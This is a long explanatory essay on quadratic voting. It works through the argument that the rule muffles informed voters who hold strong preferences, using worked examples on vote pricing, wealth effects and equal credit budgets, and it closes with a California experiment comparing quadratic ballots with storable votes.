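# Does quadratic voting punish strong preferences, and what does that mean for informed voters?

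## Quadratic voting and the argument that it punishes strong preferences

Quadratic voting lets a person cast several votes on one question, at a cost equal to the square of the number of votes. One vote costs 1, two votes cost 4 and three votes cost 9. Economists developed it so that decisions would reflect how much people care about the result as well as how many are on each side. Advocates have proposed it for referendums, company votes and opinion surveys, and state legislators in Colorado have used it to rank spending bills.

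One complaint about quadratic voting is that it punishes people with strong preferences, who want to cast many votes, by making many votes expensive. If those people feel strongly because they know more than their neighbours, the rule seems to limit the influence of the voters a group should most want to hear.

### What a vote costs

Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a park. Each resident may buy votes for or against it, or buy none, and the side with more votes wins. The price is as follows.

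| Votes on one question | Total cost | Cost of the last vote | Average cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 | 10 |

Casting v votes costs v² in total, so vote number v costs v² − (v − 1)² = 2v − 1. The third vote costs 5 and the tenth costs 19, with each vote costing 2 more than the one before it. The average cost per vote also rises, from 1 for someone who casts a single vote to 10 for someone who casts ten. The number of votes a person can buy is the square root of what they spend, so spending four times as much buys twice as many votes, and spending a hundred times as much buys ten times as many.

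The rule has two versions, which differ in what voters pay with. In *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl 2015), they pay in dollars, and the government divides the takings equally among all the voters. If 1,000 voters pay a total of $10,000, each gets $10 back. A voter who spent $9 on three votes ends up $1 ahead, even if her side lost, while one who spent $100 on ten votes ends up $90 behind.

One drawback of using money is that $100 means less to a rich voter than to a poor one. The other version uses credits, an artificial currency that voters receive in equal amounts and can spend only on votes. *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) gives each voter a stock of credits to spread over many decisions. A person who votes heavily on one decision therefore has less influence over the others.

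In 2019, the 41 Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives tried the credits version on a list of 107 bills, with 100 tokens each, as Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reported. A member could cast ten votes for one bill, five for each of four bills, or one for each of 100 bills. Each plan uses all 100 tokens, but the totals are 10, 20 and 100 votes. Colorado legislators continued to hold such polls until at least spring 2023, according to *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, an account by RadicalxChange, the foundation that supplied the software. The polls later ran into legal trouble over their secrecy, not the quadratic rule. KUNC's *Judge orders Colorado lawmakers to stop using secret ballot system* (2024) describes a hearing at which the judge worried that anonymous ballots hid from the public how strongly legislators felt.

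Arguments about quadratic voting usually compare it with one of two simpler rules. Under one person, one vote, each voter has exactly one vote on each question, whatever they feel or know. Under linear voting, every additional vote costs the same as the first, much as an investor gains votes in a company by buying shares. A voter with 100 credits who cares only about the park can cast one vote on it under one person, one vote, ten under quadratic voting, and a hundred under linear voting at one credit a vote.

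### A majority that hardly cares

Posner and Weyl use the park to show what goes wrong with ordinary majority rule. Suppose 10,000 people would each value the park at $100, and 11,000 people would each value its absence at $2. Under one person, one vote, the park loses by 11,000 to 10,000. Its supporters would have gained $1,000,000 and its opponents would have lost $22,000, so the town passes up a net gain of $978,000. A ballot with one vote per person records which side each resident is on but not preference intensity, the amount by which a voter thinks one outcome is better than the other.

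Posner and Weyl's real-world example is Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage in California in 2008 with 52 percent of the vote. They argue that the ban greatly harmed gay and lesbian Californians, while most of its supporters gained little beyond moral or religious vindication. The dollar values they attach to each side are guesses, and they present them as rough.

Posner and Weyl find the existing constitutional protections for minorities all crude. A supermajority requirement protects any large enough minority, whether or not it feels strongly, and makes gridlock more likely. Judicial review depends on who appointed the judges. The assemblies of ancient Sparta came closer to measuring intensity, because officials judged a vote by the loudness of the shouting. A keen minority could drown out a half-hearted majority as long as the minority was not too small.

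Linear voting, which sells votes at a flat price, leaves out everyone who values a vote at less than that price, however many of them there are. The Big Questions' blog post *Quadratic Voting* (2018) gives an example. Suppose casting a vote is worth $2 to Ann and $4 to Ben. If votes are to track how much people care, Ben should have twice as many as Ann. But at a flat price of $3, Ann buys none and Ben may buy quite a few.

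Quadratic voting sets a price meant to avoid both failures. Lalley and Weyl argue that, if all voters see the same chance of changing the result, this price leads them to buy votes in proportion to how strong their preferences are. In the park example, each supporter would then cast 50 votes for every one an opponent cast, and the park would win by about 45 to 1.

In 1977, before quadratic voting had its name, Theodore Groves and John Ledyard suggested quadratic prices for deciding how much of a public good to provide. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser then gave the first version of the proportionality argument (both described in Lalley and Weyl 2018, *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*). The economist Glen Weyl applied the idea to yes-or-no votes in 2012, worked out the mathematics with the statistician Steven Lalley, and made the political case with the law professor Eric Posner.

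### Wanting different things and believing different things

People can disagree in a vote for two quite different reasons, and voting theory keeps them apart.

In a private-values setting, voters want different things and each knows what they want. For example, three flatmates might vote on whether to paint the kitchen yellow or white. One loves yellow and the other two mildly prefer white. Nobody is mistaken, and there is no fact about the right colour that a better-informed flatmate could supply. They only have to settle whose wishes prevail, and a fair answer may depend on how much each of them minds.

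Lalley and Weyl prove their main results in a setting where each voter has a value that measures how much she wants one outcome over the other. She knows her own value but not anyone else's, and she gains or loses that amount depending on the result. Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting. An Experiment on Four California Propositions*, make the same assumption in the theory behind their experiment. Voters in these models therefore cannot be wrong about what is good for them, although they can be unsure how others will vote.

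In a common-values setting, all voters want the same result but are unsure which option will bring it about. For example, five hikers at a fork in the path all want to get back to the car but disagree about which branch leads there. Each vote expresses a judgement, which can be false. If one hiker walked the route last summer, her competence, the actual probability that her judgement is right, is higher than that of the others. This makes her an informed voter in the sense used here. If the group ignores her and takes the wrong branch, she gets lost along with everyone else.

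Many real questions involve both preferences and beliefs. Residents may disagree about the park both because only some of them have small children and because they hold different beliefs about whether the site floods.

Analyzing both settings requires the pivotal probability, which is the chance that one more vote changes the outcome. When three friends choose between two films by majority vote, the third friend's vote matters only if the other two disagree. If each of those two is equally likely to pick either film, the pivotal probability is one half. In a city-wide referendum, it is usually tiny.

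How much a vote is worth to its buyer depends on the pivotal probability. Posner and Weyl imagine two voters, Pro and Con, under linear voting at $1 a vote. Pro expects to gain $1,000 if a project goes ahead, and Con expects to lose $50. If each extra vote shifts the chance of approval by one percentage point, a vote is worth $10 to Pro and 50 cents to Con. Pro therefore buys many votes and Con buys none. Con's neighbours in the same position also buy none, even if there are more than twenty of them, so that their combined losses exceed Pro's gain.

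*Voting like mechanisms which address size of preferences*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, concludes that under quadratic voting a voter should buy votes in proportion to how much she cares multiplied by the chance of tipping the result. Someone who cares a great deal but thinks her cause is hopeless will therefore buy few votes.

### The argument in steps

Supporters and opponents of quadratic voting agree that it makes strong votes expensive. The headline of a favourable Bloomberg Businessweek article described the rule as making zealotry expensive. *Why Quadratic Voting Empowers the Mediocre Majority*, a blog post by the blockchain firm Chainscore Labs, describes the same feature as a tax on conviction and complains that it lets many poorly informed voters overrule a few experts.

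A hypothetical town vote on closing a footbridge illustrates the worry. Each resident has 100 credits. The engineer who inspected the bridge, herself a resident, saw cracks in it and badly wants it closed, so she spends all her credits on ten votes. Eleven neighbours who would rather keep their short walk to the shops spend one credit each. Nobody else votes. The bridge stays open by eleven votes to ten, although the engineer spent 100 credits and her neighbours spent 11 in total.

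Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Quadratic voting charges more per vote to those who vote more strongly.
2. This reduces their influence below what it should be.
3. Strong preferences often come from knowledge.

Therefore, quadratic voting muffles informed voters.

Premise 1 is about how many credits voters spent per vote. The engineer spent 10 credits per vote, while her neighbours spent 1.

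Premise 2 moves from what a vote costs to how much influence a voter ends up with, and the word "should" requires a standard for judging that influence. Chainscore Labs measures the loss against linear voting, where a holder with 10,000 times as many tokens as another has 10,000 times as many votes. Under quadratic voting, she has only 100 times as many. One could also measure a voter's influence against the strength of her preference or the probability that she is right. These standards may disagree, so a critic who asserts premise 2 has to pick one. Some critics make the opposite complaint, that quadratic voting gives people with intense preferences too much power. Posner's *Tyler Cowen on quadratic voting* responds to the economist's doubts by defending the protection that the rule offers to intense minorities.

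Premise 3 is a claim about people, so whether it is true doesn't depend on the voting rule. Chainscore Labs bases it on a correlation between expertise and stake, meaning how much a voter would in fact gain from the right outcome over the wrong one. On this view, those with the most to lose from a bad decision are also the best informed about it. The post asserts this correlation without offering data that a reader could check. The engineer illustrates another way strong feeling might come from knowledge. She may cross the bridge no more often than anyone else, so that her stake is ordinary, and feel strongly because of what she saw underneath it.

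The conclusion is about informed voters, so it applies where there is something to be informed about, as with common values. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance*, published online in *Management Science* in November 2025, makes a more careful version of the argument. It argues that quadratic voting can do worse than linear voting when voters are uncertain, because a price that rises with each vote can discourage better-informed voters from conveying what they know. The paper claims only that this can happen under certain conditions, whereas the three-step argument is about quadratic voting in general.

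The rule's designers hoped for nearly the opposite. Lalley and Weyl fault ordinary democracy for ignoring "intensity of preference or knowledge". They mean that it prevents people from giving up influence on some issues to gain more on others. In their view, the engineer should be able to vote less on parks and more on bridges.

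## How the price of a vote relates to influence

Premise 1 of the argument, that intense voters pay more per vote, is true by construction, but it does not follow that this pushes their influence below what it should be (premise 2). A voter's influence depends on how many votes she buys, and people with strong preferences have more reason to buy. The simplest case is a vote with money and private values, in which each voter can spend as much as she likes.

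### How many votes a person buys

Let u be a voter's preference intensity, measured as the number of dollars by which she prefers one result to the other, and let p be the pivotal probability, the chance that one more vote changes the result. One more vote is then worth pu to her. In Posner and Weyl's example, a vote was worth $10 to Pro and 50 cents to Con.

Against this stands the price. If voters can buy fractions of a vote, someone who already holds v votes pays for more at a rate of 2v, the derivative of v². She goes on buying as long as an extra vote is worth more than it costs, and she stops when the two are equal:

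pu = 2v, so v = pu/2.

Pro therefore buys 5 votes for $25, and Con buys a quarter of a vote for about 6 cents. Pro has 20 times as much to gain as Con has to lose, and buys 20 times as many votes. Con and the neighbours in the same position bought nothing at a flat price, but under quadratic prices 21 of them buy 5.25 votes in total and defeat Pro. Measured in dollars, that is the right result, since a win for Pro would lose them $1,050 and gain Pro $1,000.

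The pattern also holds with whole votes, as in an example from The Big Questions. If a vote is worth $8 to you, you buy a first vote for $1, a second for $3, a third for $5 and a fourth for $7, but not a fifth for $9. Your cousin values a vote at $24, three times as much as you do, so he buys twelve, three times as many.

Each side's vote total is p/2 times the sum of its members' intensities. Since p/2 is the same for both sides, the side that cares more in total wins, whether it consists of a few people who care a lot or many who care a little.

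The derivation assumes that all voters see the same p, that a voter's own purchases do not change it, and that nobody spends enough to feel poorer. Lalley and Weyl compare such a voter to a shopper in a large market, who treats prices as fixed because her own purchases are too small to move them. *Quadratic Voting* summarises two early experiments, one in the laboratory and one in the field. Participants generally bought votes in proportion to their values, with some noise, though they did not behave exactly as game theory predicts.

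### Why the square

Suppose that v votes cost vᵏ instead, where k is some number above 1. An extra vote then costs k times v to the power k − 1. Setting this equal to pu gives

v = (pu/k)^(1/(k − 1)),

so votes are proportional to u to the power 1/(k − 1). When k is 2, that power is 1, and votes are proportional to intensity itself. The table compares two voters who see the same p, one of whom cares five times as much as the other.

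| Rule | Her votes, as a multiple of his | Her total bill | Her average price per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.5 | 25 | 125 times his | 5 times his |
| k = 2 (quadratic voting) | 5 | 25 times his | 5 times his |
| k = 3 | about 2.2 | about 11 times his | 5 times his |
| One person, one vote | 1 | no charge | no charge |

The last column shows that the more intense voter pays five times as much per vote as the other voter under every paid rule. Yet she ends up with 25 times as many votes as he does at k = 1.5, and barely more than twice as many at k = 3. Her influence therefore can't be inferred from the price she pays per vote. This undermines the three-step argument, because the step from premise 1 to premise 2 relies on that inference. A larger bill doesn't mean less influence either, since her bill is largest, relative to his, under the rule that gives her the most influence.

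The table leaves out linear voting, where k = 1, because the formula doesn't work there. Every extra vote costs the same and is worth pu. If pu is above the price, the voter keeps buying until her money runs out or she has bought so many votes that the result is hardly in doubt and p falls. If pu is below the price, she buys nothing. A small difference in how strongly she feels can therefore decide whether she buys many votes or none.

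Lalley and Weyl describe the two extremes. As k falls towards 1, a voter with a slightly greater value than another buys vastly more votes, and the voter with the strongest preference becomes a dictator. As k grows very large, everyone buys one vote, as under one person, one vote. They also prove that the quadratic rule is the only pricing rule that always picks the side with the greater total value, whatever the number of voters, their values and the p they share. Votes are proportional to values only if the cost of an extra vote rises in proportion to the number of votes bought, which happens only when the total cost is quadratic.

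Other exponents often give the right outcome too, and the choice of exponent changes it only when the vote is close. In Posner and Weyl's park vote, if v votes cost v³, each supporter would buy about seven votes for every one an opponent bought, instead of 50, and the park would still win easily.

In large electorates, other price schedules can also lead to the same decisions as the square. Eguia and Xefteris (2021) point out in *Implementation by Vote-Buying Mechanisms* that p is then tiny and everyone buys very few votes, so the outcome depends only on how fast the cost grows near zero. Any well-behaved schedule on which a 1 percent increase in votes raises the cost by about 2 percent there leads to the same decisions as the square, including an odd trigonometric one they constructed. In another of their examples, each person in a quarter of the population would pay ten times as much for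 their side as each person in the other three quarters would. The quarter wins if k is below about 3.1. In their calculations with at least 10,000 voters and roughly these values, quadratic prices chose the better option more than 99.9 percent of the time, and majority voting did so less than 0.01 percent of the time.

The familiar price list of 1, 4 and 9 for one, two and three votes works badly in a large electorate because it sells only whole votes. Suppose one more vote in a referendum has a one-in-a-million chance of mattering. Someone who would gain $1,000 from the result should buy 0.0005 of a vote. If the smallest unit on sale is a whole vote at $1, she buys none, and neither does anyone else to whom a vote is worth less than $1. Linear voting has the same fault. In a large electorate, influence can be proportional to strength of preference only if very small fractions of a vote are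 on sale or voters buy for reasons other than swinging the result.

### Four meanings of "punish"

Someone who complains that quadratic voting punishes strong preferences could have at least four different things in mind.

Under quadratic voting, a voter with strong preferences pays a higher price per vote, but that doesn't mean the rule punishes her. The table shows that she would also pay more per vote under a rule that gave her far too much influence.

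A voter's payment and her net gain both grow with the square of how much she cares, so although the larger payment looks like a penalty, she gains proportionately more from it. A voter who cares five times as much buys five times as many votes, pays 25 times as much, and comes out ahead by 25 times as much. If winning is worth u to her and each vote raises her chance of winning by p, then v votes are worth puv to her and cost v². She buys v = pu/2 votes, which are worth p²u²/2 and cost p²u²/4, so her net gain is p²u²/4, the same amount she paid. For example, Pro pays $25 for votes worth $50, while Con pays about 6 cents for votes worth about 12 cents. Pro could have bought a quarter of a vote for the same price as Con, but would have been worse off.

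The complaint might instead be that quadratic voting gives intense voters less influence than another rule would. It gives them less than linear voting does, but more than one person, one vote. Chainscore Labs compares it with linear voting, but giving intense voters less influence than linear voting does is a fault only if linear voting gives them the right amount. When votes are sold at a flat price, linear voting gives them far too much, judged by total value.

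Finally, a critic could mean that intense voters have less influence than welfare requires. Premise 2 depends on this reading. If the aim is to choose the option with the greater total value, a voter who cares five times as much should have five times the influence, and under the assumptions so far, that voter does. Lalley and Weyl acknowledge that other aims are possible, including aims that consider who gains and who loses, and say they chose this one because economists have studied it most. But someone who wants strong preferences to count more than in proportion to their strength would have to explain why.

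To compare the rules, suppose four residents of a street are voting on whether to allow a late-night bar. One opposes it with an intensity of 10, and the other three support it with an intensity of 3 each. Opposition totals 10 and support totals 9, so the bar should lose. If each supporter's intensity rises to 4, support totals 12 and the bar should win. The table gives each side's votes, scaled so that someone with an intensity of 1 would cast one vote.

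| Rule | One opponent at 10, three supporters at 3 | One opponent at 10, three supporters at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 1 to 3, bar wins | 1 to 3, bar wins |
| k = 3 | 3.2 to 5.2, bar wins | 3.2 to 6, bar wins |
| k = 2 (quadratic voting) | 10 to 9, bar loses | 10 to 12, bar wins |
| k = 1.5 | 100 to 27, bar loses | 100 to 48, bar loses |

Only the quadratic rule gives the right result in both cases. The cubic rule and one person, one vote give the lone opponent too little weight in the first case, and k = 1.5 gives her too much in the second.

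In the first case, suppose one unit of intensity is worth $100 and each vote shifts the chance of the result by two percentage points. (With only four voters, this shift would really change as people bought votes, so the figures only illustrate the arithmetic.) The opponent buys ten votes for $100 and each supporter buys three for $9. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) assumes that each person's payment is split equally among the other voters. On that assumption, each supporter receives about $39 and ends up $30 ahead in cash, but misses out on a bar worth $300 to her. The opponent pays far more than anyone else, a net $91, but she gets her way against three neighbours, a result worth $1,000 to her.

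### When voters see different chances of a tie

The result so far assumes that all voters see the same pivotal probability. Lalley and Weyl use this assumption to explain the rule, but they also prove that it is not strictly true.

In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl draw each voter's value at random from a distribution that everyone knows. They then look for an equilibrium, a way of voting in which nobody could do better by changing only her own vote. If values balance out on average, everyone in a large population buys votes almost in proportion to her value. If the population leans one way, nearly everyone still does, except that a voter on the losing side whose value is at the very end of the range buys enough votes to swing the result by herself.

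Equilibrium has to include a small chance that such an extremist turns up. Suppose a large town leans towards building a park and no opponent would ever try to buy the result. The park would be almost certain to win, p would be close to zero, and nobody would spend much on votes. But then a determined opponent could buy the election for very little, and would. The small chance of an extremist keeps p from vanishing, which leads supporters to buy enough votes that only the most extreme opponent would find it worthwhile to outbid them.

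When the population contains an extremist, she has as many votes as everyone else combined, and the side with the smaller total value can win. The rule then fails by giving the most intense voter too much influence, which is the opposite of the critics' complaint. This is rare, because the probability that the population contains an extremist is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of voters. Lalley and Weyl prove that the expected loss of welfare approaches zero as N grows, assuming that values have an upper limit. When enormous values are more common, Weyl finds that the loss can shrink much more slowly, in one case only in proportion to 1/√N.

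Extremists appear even when everybody knows how the population leans. A different problem arises when voters are unsure how it leans, because each voter's own opinion is then weak evidence of what others think. Weyl compares it to a poll of one person. Suppose most people expect a proposal to pass. An opponent can treat her own view as a slight sign that opposition is more common than people think, which would make the vote closer. A supporter treats his own view as a sign that the proposal will pass comfortably. The opponent therefore estimates a higher p and buys more votes for each dollar of intensity. Weyl calls this the Bayesian underdog effect, after work by David Myatt on elections in which turning out to vote is a burden. His real-world example is the 2012 American election, in which he says Republicans thought a close result more likely than Democrats did.

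For example, suppose a proposal would give each supporter $1,000 and cost each opponent $900, and the two sides are equal in number. Supporters estimate p at 1 percent and buy 5 votes each. Opponents estimate it at 1.2 percent and buy 5.4 votes each. The opponents win even though they have less at stake.

The bias is limited because it would reverse if it grew large enough to turn the favourite into the underdog. Weyl measures the damage on a scale from 0, for always choosing the option with the greater total value, to 100 percent, for always choosing the other one. A coin toss would score 50 percent. In all his examples, quadratic voting scores 5 percent or less. One person, one vote usually scores above 10 percent but sometimes does better. When values follow a symmetrical bell curve around an uncertain average, the majority is always on the side with the greater total, so one person, one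 vote makes no mistakes in a large population, while quadratic voting scores up to 2.2 percent.

Weyl compares quadratic voting with one person, one vote using Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage. He supposes that 4 percent of the electorate would pay an average of $34,000 each to defeat the ban, and that the other 96 percent would pay an average of $5,000 each to get their way, whether they support or oppose it. Voters expect 52 percent of the electorate to support the ban, give or take about 5 percentage points. Quadratic voting then scores about 4 percent, while one person, one vote scores about 47 percent, hardly better than a coin toss. If the margin of uncertainty is 20 points instead, quadratic voting scores 1.2 percent and one person, one vote scores 7 percent.

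These results for Proposition 8 come from a model, not an actual quadratic vote, and they depend on the dollar values that Weyl put into it. At 52 percent support, the 96 percent favour the ban by a net amount averaging $400 per member of the whole electorate. The other 4 percent outweigh this only if the ban would cost them more than $10,000 each on average. That may well be a safe assumption about people who would lose the right to marry. But if it were false, the ban would be the better option by the model's own standard, and the 47 percent would be little evidence of a fault in majority rule.

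Voters might also misjudge p, as most people presumably would. Weyl considers errors unrelated to how much a voter cares. When the two sides are evenly balanced on average, such errors do lasting damage. By his formula, quadratic voting loses about 15 percent if the spread of the errors equals their average size, compared with about 10 percent for one person, one vote when values follow a bell curve. When the population leans one way, the errors mostly cancel out. A tendency to overestimate p can even help, because ordinary voters then buy more votes, which raises the price of swinging the result alone.

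The mathematics behind these findings is less certain than Lalley and Weyl's theorems. Weyl says he proves none of the paper's results fully rigorously. He says he is at least 90 percent confident in some of them and closer to 75 percent confident in others, including the one his analysis of uncertain populations depends on.

### Willingness to pay and wealth

So far intensity has meant willingness to pay, but people with more money are willing to pay more for the same thing. This is a serious objection to selling votes, and probably the first one most people would raise.

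Eguia and Xefteris estimate how much wealth increases a voter's influence. In their model, a voter's weight depends on how much she cares divided by how much an extra dollar matters to her. They assume that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the income, and they compare an American household income of $142,000, at the 80th percentile in 2019, with one of $28,000, at the 20th. Under quadratic voting, the richer person has about five times as much influence as a poorer person who cares just as much. If v votes cost v⁴, she would have about 1.7 times as much. A steeper price makes every difference in willingness to pay count for less, so it reduces the advantage of wealth but also the extra influence of people who care more.

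The harm from giving rich voters extra weight depends on whether rich and poor disagree. If they divide in the same way over a leash law for dogs, the extra weight is spread over both sides and largely cancels out. It doesn't cancel out when they take opposite sides, as in this example of a tax on second homes. Suppose that 100 rich residents would each lose one unit of well-being from the tax, 120 poor residents would each gain two, and a dollar matters five times as much to the poor. The poor would gain 240 units in total and the rich would lose 100. But the rich would be willing to pay more to block the tax than the poor would to pass it, by 500 to 240, so quadratic voting would reject it, while one person, one vote would pass it by 120 to 100.

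The economist Steven Landsburg, who writes The Big Questions, replied to a reader who worried about Jeff Bezos that Bezos is going to get more of something than other people do, and that anyone who objects should discuss redistributing income instead of changing the voting scheme. That does not help a town that has to vote this year, with incomes as they are. The payments could also go to the people who lose the vote, which would be real compensation in a small group. If a rich man spends $1 million on 1,000 votes to defeat 999 neighbours who cast one vote each, dividing the money equally among the neighbours gives each of them about $1,000. Dividing the same $1 million among a million voters gives them $1 each.

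Another defence compares quadratic voting with current politics. The Dish's *Buying Votes Directly* (2012) quotes the economist Steven Levitt, who argued that the rich already have far more influence than the poor through campaign contributions. In his version of the rule, $40 million would buy about 500 votes, while a donor who spent that much on a campaign would hope to change many more. (At v² dollars for v votes, that sum would buy about 6,300, which is still not many.) Levitt suggested that the scheme might be more democratic than the present system if campaign spending were limited. Without limits, rich people could buy both votes and advertising. He also conceded that it would be much cheaper to pay many uninterested citizens for their first votes than to buy a hundredth vote of one's own.

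A more direct remedy is to charge rich people more for votes. Eguia and Xefteris show that, at least in theory, wealth would not affect the result if people who valued an extra dollar less paid proportionately more for the same number of votes. On their assumption about income, the person at the 80th percentile would pay about five times as much as the person at the 20th. The organizers would need to know everyone's wealth and how much an extra dollar matters to people at each level of wealth, which Eguia and Xefteris accept will not always be plausible.

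Even with these replies, the money version measures how much people will pay, which matches how much they care only among people who value a dollar about equally. For voters with money, though, the error is again the opposite of what premise 2 requires, because a rich voter with strong preferences gets more influence than her intensity warrants. A poor voter gets too little influence because of her income, whether her preferences are strong or weak.

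Most practical proposals avoid the problem by giving everyone an equal budget of credits instead. In *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) say a key reason the original rule is so rarely used is that it does not limit voters' budgets.

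## Equal credit budgets in theory and in practice

When votes cost money, a person who cares more can spend more, so her influence rises in proportion to how much she cares. When everyone has an equal budget of credits, someone who cares more than her neighbours about everything on the ballot can't spend more in total than they can. The charge that quadratic voting punishes strong preferences is therefore harder to answer when voters use credits than when they use money.

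### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a voter has B credits to spread over several questions. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be her gain from getting her way on each one, and assume that an extra vote has the same chance p of changing the result on any of them. Casting v₁ votes on the first question is then worth pu₁v₁ to her. She wants to maximize the total, p(u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …), while keeping v₁² + v₂² + … equal to B.

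On question k, an extra vote brings her puₖ and costs 2vₖ credits, so each credit she spends there brings her puₖ/2vₖ. If a credit did more for her on one question than on another, she could gain by moving some credits across. She has found the best division when a credit does equally well everywhere, which happens when her votes on each question are proportional to its importance to her. The size of the budget then settles the scale:

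vₖ = √B × uₖ / √(u₁² + u₂² + …).

In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, the published version of their California study, Casella and Sanchez give this derivation for a budget of 1 and credit the model to Glen Weyl. They call the assumption of a constant p strong and unlikely to hold in general, but they think voters may not notice the difference.

A voter with 100 credits cares about a library and a bus route in the proportion 4 to 3. Under quadratic voting, she casts 8 votes on the library and 6 on the bus route, using 64 and 36 credits. Under a linear budget, at one credit a vote, she would put all 100 votes on the library, because each vote there is worth more to her than a vote on the bus route. Her ballot would show that she cares more about the library, but not how much more.

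Now compare a specialist, who cares about one question only, with a generalist, who cares equally about that question and three others. Each has 100 credits. (Under a linear budget the generalist has no reason to prefer one split to another, so the table assumes an even one.)

| Rule | Specialist's votes on her question | Generalist's votes on each of his four | Total votes, specialist and generalist |
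|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 1 | 1 | 1 and 4 |
| Quadratic voting | 10 | 5 | 10 and 20 |
| Linear voting | 100 | 25 | 100 and 100 |

Under quadratic voting, the specialist casts half as many votes in total as the generalist, which a critic can fairly call a penalty for caring about one thing. But she outvotes him two to one on the question she cares about, which she could not do under one person, one vote.

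Total votes are also a poor guide to who does well. Suppose that getting her way is worth 40 units to the specialist, and that the generalist has the same total at stake, 10 units on each of his four questions. Her 10 votes are worth 10 × 40p, or 400p, and his 20 votes are worth 20 × 10p, or 200p, so she gets twice as much from half as many votes. Under one person, one vote they would do equally well, and under a linear budget she would do four times as well as he would.

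None of this works with a single question. If a town gives each resident 100 credits to vote on a footbridge, and the credits then expire, nobody has a reason to save them. Everyone casts ten votes, and the result is the same as under one person, one vote. The engineer came close to winning only because her eleven neighbours spent one credit each. They would hold back only if they had something else to spend their credits on. Otherwise they would each cast ten votes too, and she would lose by 110 to 10.

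Georgescu and colleagues suggest that results for the money version carry over to fixed budgets in a very large society, because each person would want to spend so little that even a tiny budget would cover it. That seems doubtful. A voter who pays in money holds back because she would like to keep it. In their definition of the credit version, leftover credits are worth nothing, so a voter will spend them even on something she barely cares about.

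### Caring a lot about everything

Multiplying every u in the formula by ten does not change the votes. A voter who cares enormously about the library and the bus casts the same 8 and 6 votes as one who cares about them mildly in the same proportion. A voter's ballot therefore shows how much each question matters to her relative to the others, but it can't be used to compare how strongly she and other voters feel.

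This can lead to bad decisions. Imagine a village with five voters and four questions. Three parents depend on the bus, the clinic, the library and the playground, and each would lose 40 units if any one of them closed. The other two residents would each gain 10 units from parking on the playground, and care about nothing else on the ballot. The parents cast 5 votes each to keep the playground, 15 in all. The other two cast 10 votes each against it. The playground closes by 20 votes to 15, although keeping it was worth 120 units and parking on it only 20.

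This is the first case in which premise 2 of the three-step argument is true. The parents have strong preferences, and quadratic voting gives them less influence than the strength of those preferences warrants, judged by total value, the standard that the money version nearly met. One person, one vote would have saved the playground by three votes to two.

But the equal budget, not the quadratic price, hurt the parents. Under a linear budget, with their credits split evenly, they would have lost by 200 to 75. Any rule that gives people equal budgets and lets them concentrate their votes can cause the same harm. People with a great deal at stake on many questions at once do badly, while the lone expert with one strong concern, whom critics usually have in mind, does rather well with credits.

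How often this happens depends on the electorate and the ballot. Casella and Sanchez show that quadratic voting with credits still picks the side with the greater total value if the square root in the formula, which measures how much a voter cares overall, is about the same for everybody. That is more plausible with a longer list of questions, since most people care a lot about something. The errors should also largely cancel out if people who care more than average are spread evenly across both sides of each question. They did not in the village, where everyone with a lot at stake was on the same side.

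One defense of a ballot that records only relative intensity is that nobody can measure absolute intensity. Casella and Sanchez concede that comparing intensities across people is a problem with no fully satisfactory answer. If a rule gave extra votes to anyone who claimed to care ten times as much about everything, everyone would make the claim. Equal budgets remove that incentive. RadicalxChange makes the same argument for opinion polls, in which respondents otherwise gain by "shouting".

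The practice also has a respectable basis in welfare theory. Relative utilitarianism, which Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens defended in 1999, rescales each person's preferences to run from 0 to 1 before adding them up, so that nobody counts for more by having stronger feelings about everything. Equal credit budgets do something similar, although the formula scales people by a different measure.

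Sometimes, though, we can tell that one person has more at stake than another. Losing a bus, a clinic and a library is clearly worse for a parent without a car than for a neighbour with two. Robert Dahl, the political scientist who posed the problem of intense minorities in 1956, thought that "we must guess intelligently about such things". A rule that treats the parent and the neighbour alike ignores information that most people in the village have.

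Equal credit budgets are probably best understood as a form of political equality, like one person, one vote, and many people will find that attractive. But an advocate who defends them on those grounds can't also claim that voting with credits reliably selects the option with the greater total value, because the theorem supporting that claim applies to voters who can pay more when they care more.

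### Four initiatives in California

Casella and Sanchez tested quadratic voting alongside a simpler rule, storable votes, which Alessandra Casella had developed earlier. Each voter has one regular vote on every question and some bonus votes to place wherever she likes. A second bonus vote on the same question uses no more of her budget than the first, so the bonus votes work like a small linear budget on top of one person, one vote. In a large electorate, a voter does best to put all her bonus votes on her top priority, so Casella and Sanchez gave each voter only one.

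Casella and Sanchez chose four initiatives that might have reached the California ballot in November 2016. One would have restored bilingual classes in public schools, and another would have required the state police to report undocumented immigrants to the federal authorities. The other two would have lengthened the wait for teachers' tenure and made large infrastructure projects subject to a public vote. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The respondents said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the four initiatives according to importance. Casella and Sanchez then randomly offered each respondent either a bonus vote or a quadratic ballot. After removing careless and incomplete answers, they had 306 people in the bonus vote group and 313 in the quadratic group. They promised $250 to an organisation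 working for any proposal that passed.

The quadratic ballot was simplified. A respondent could cast four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with 1.2, two with 1.5, or one with 2, with each vote on a different initiative. With a budget of four credits, the exact weights would be 1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2. A respondent who voted on only one initiative therefore had a total weight of 2 instead of the 4 she would have had by voting on four.

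Many respondents accepted this loss of total weight. Forty percent chose the single heaviest vote, although under the theory only 24 percent should have done so, given the points they had allotted.

All four initiatives had the same outcome under majority voting and under the new rules. The closest was the immigration initiative, which the quadratic group rejected by 136 people to 130, and by 124.6 to 124.4 in weighted votes.

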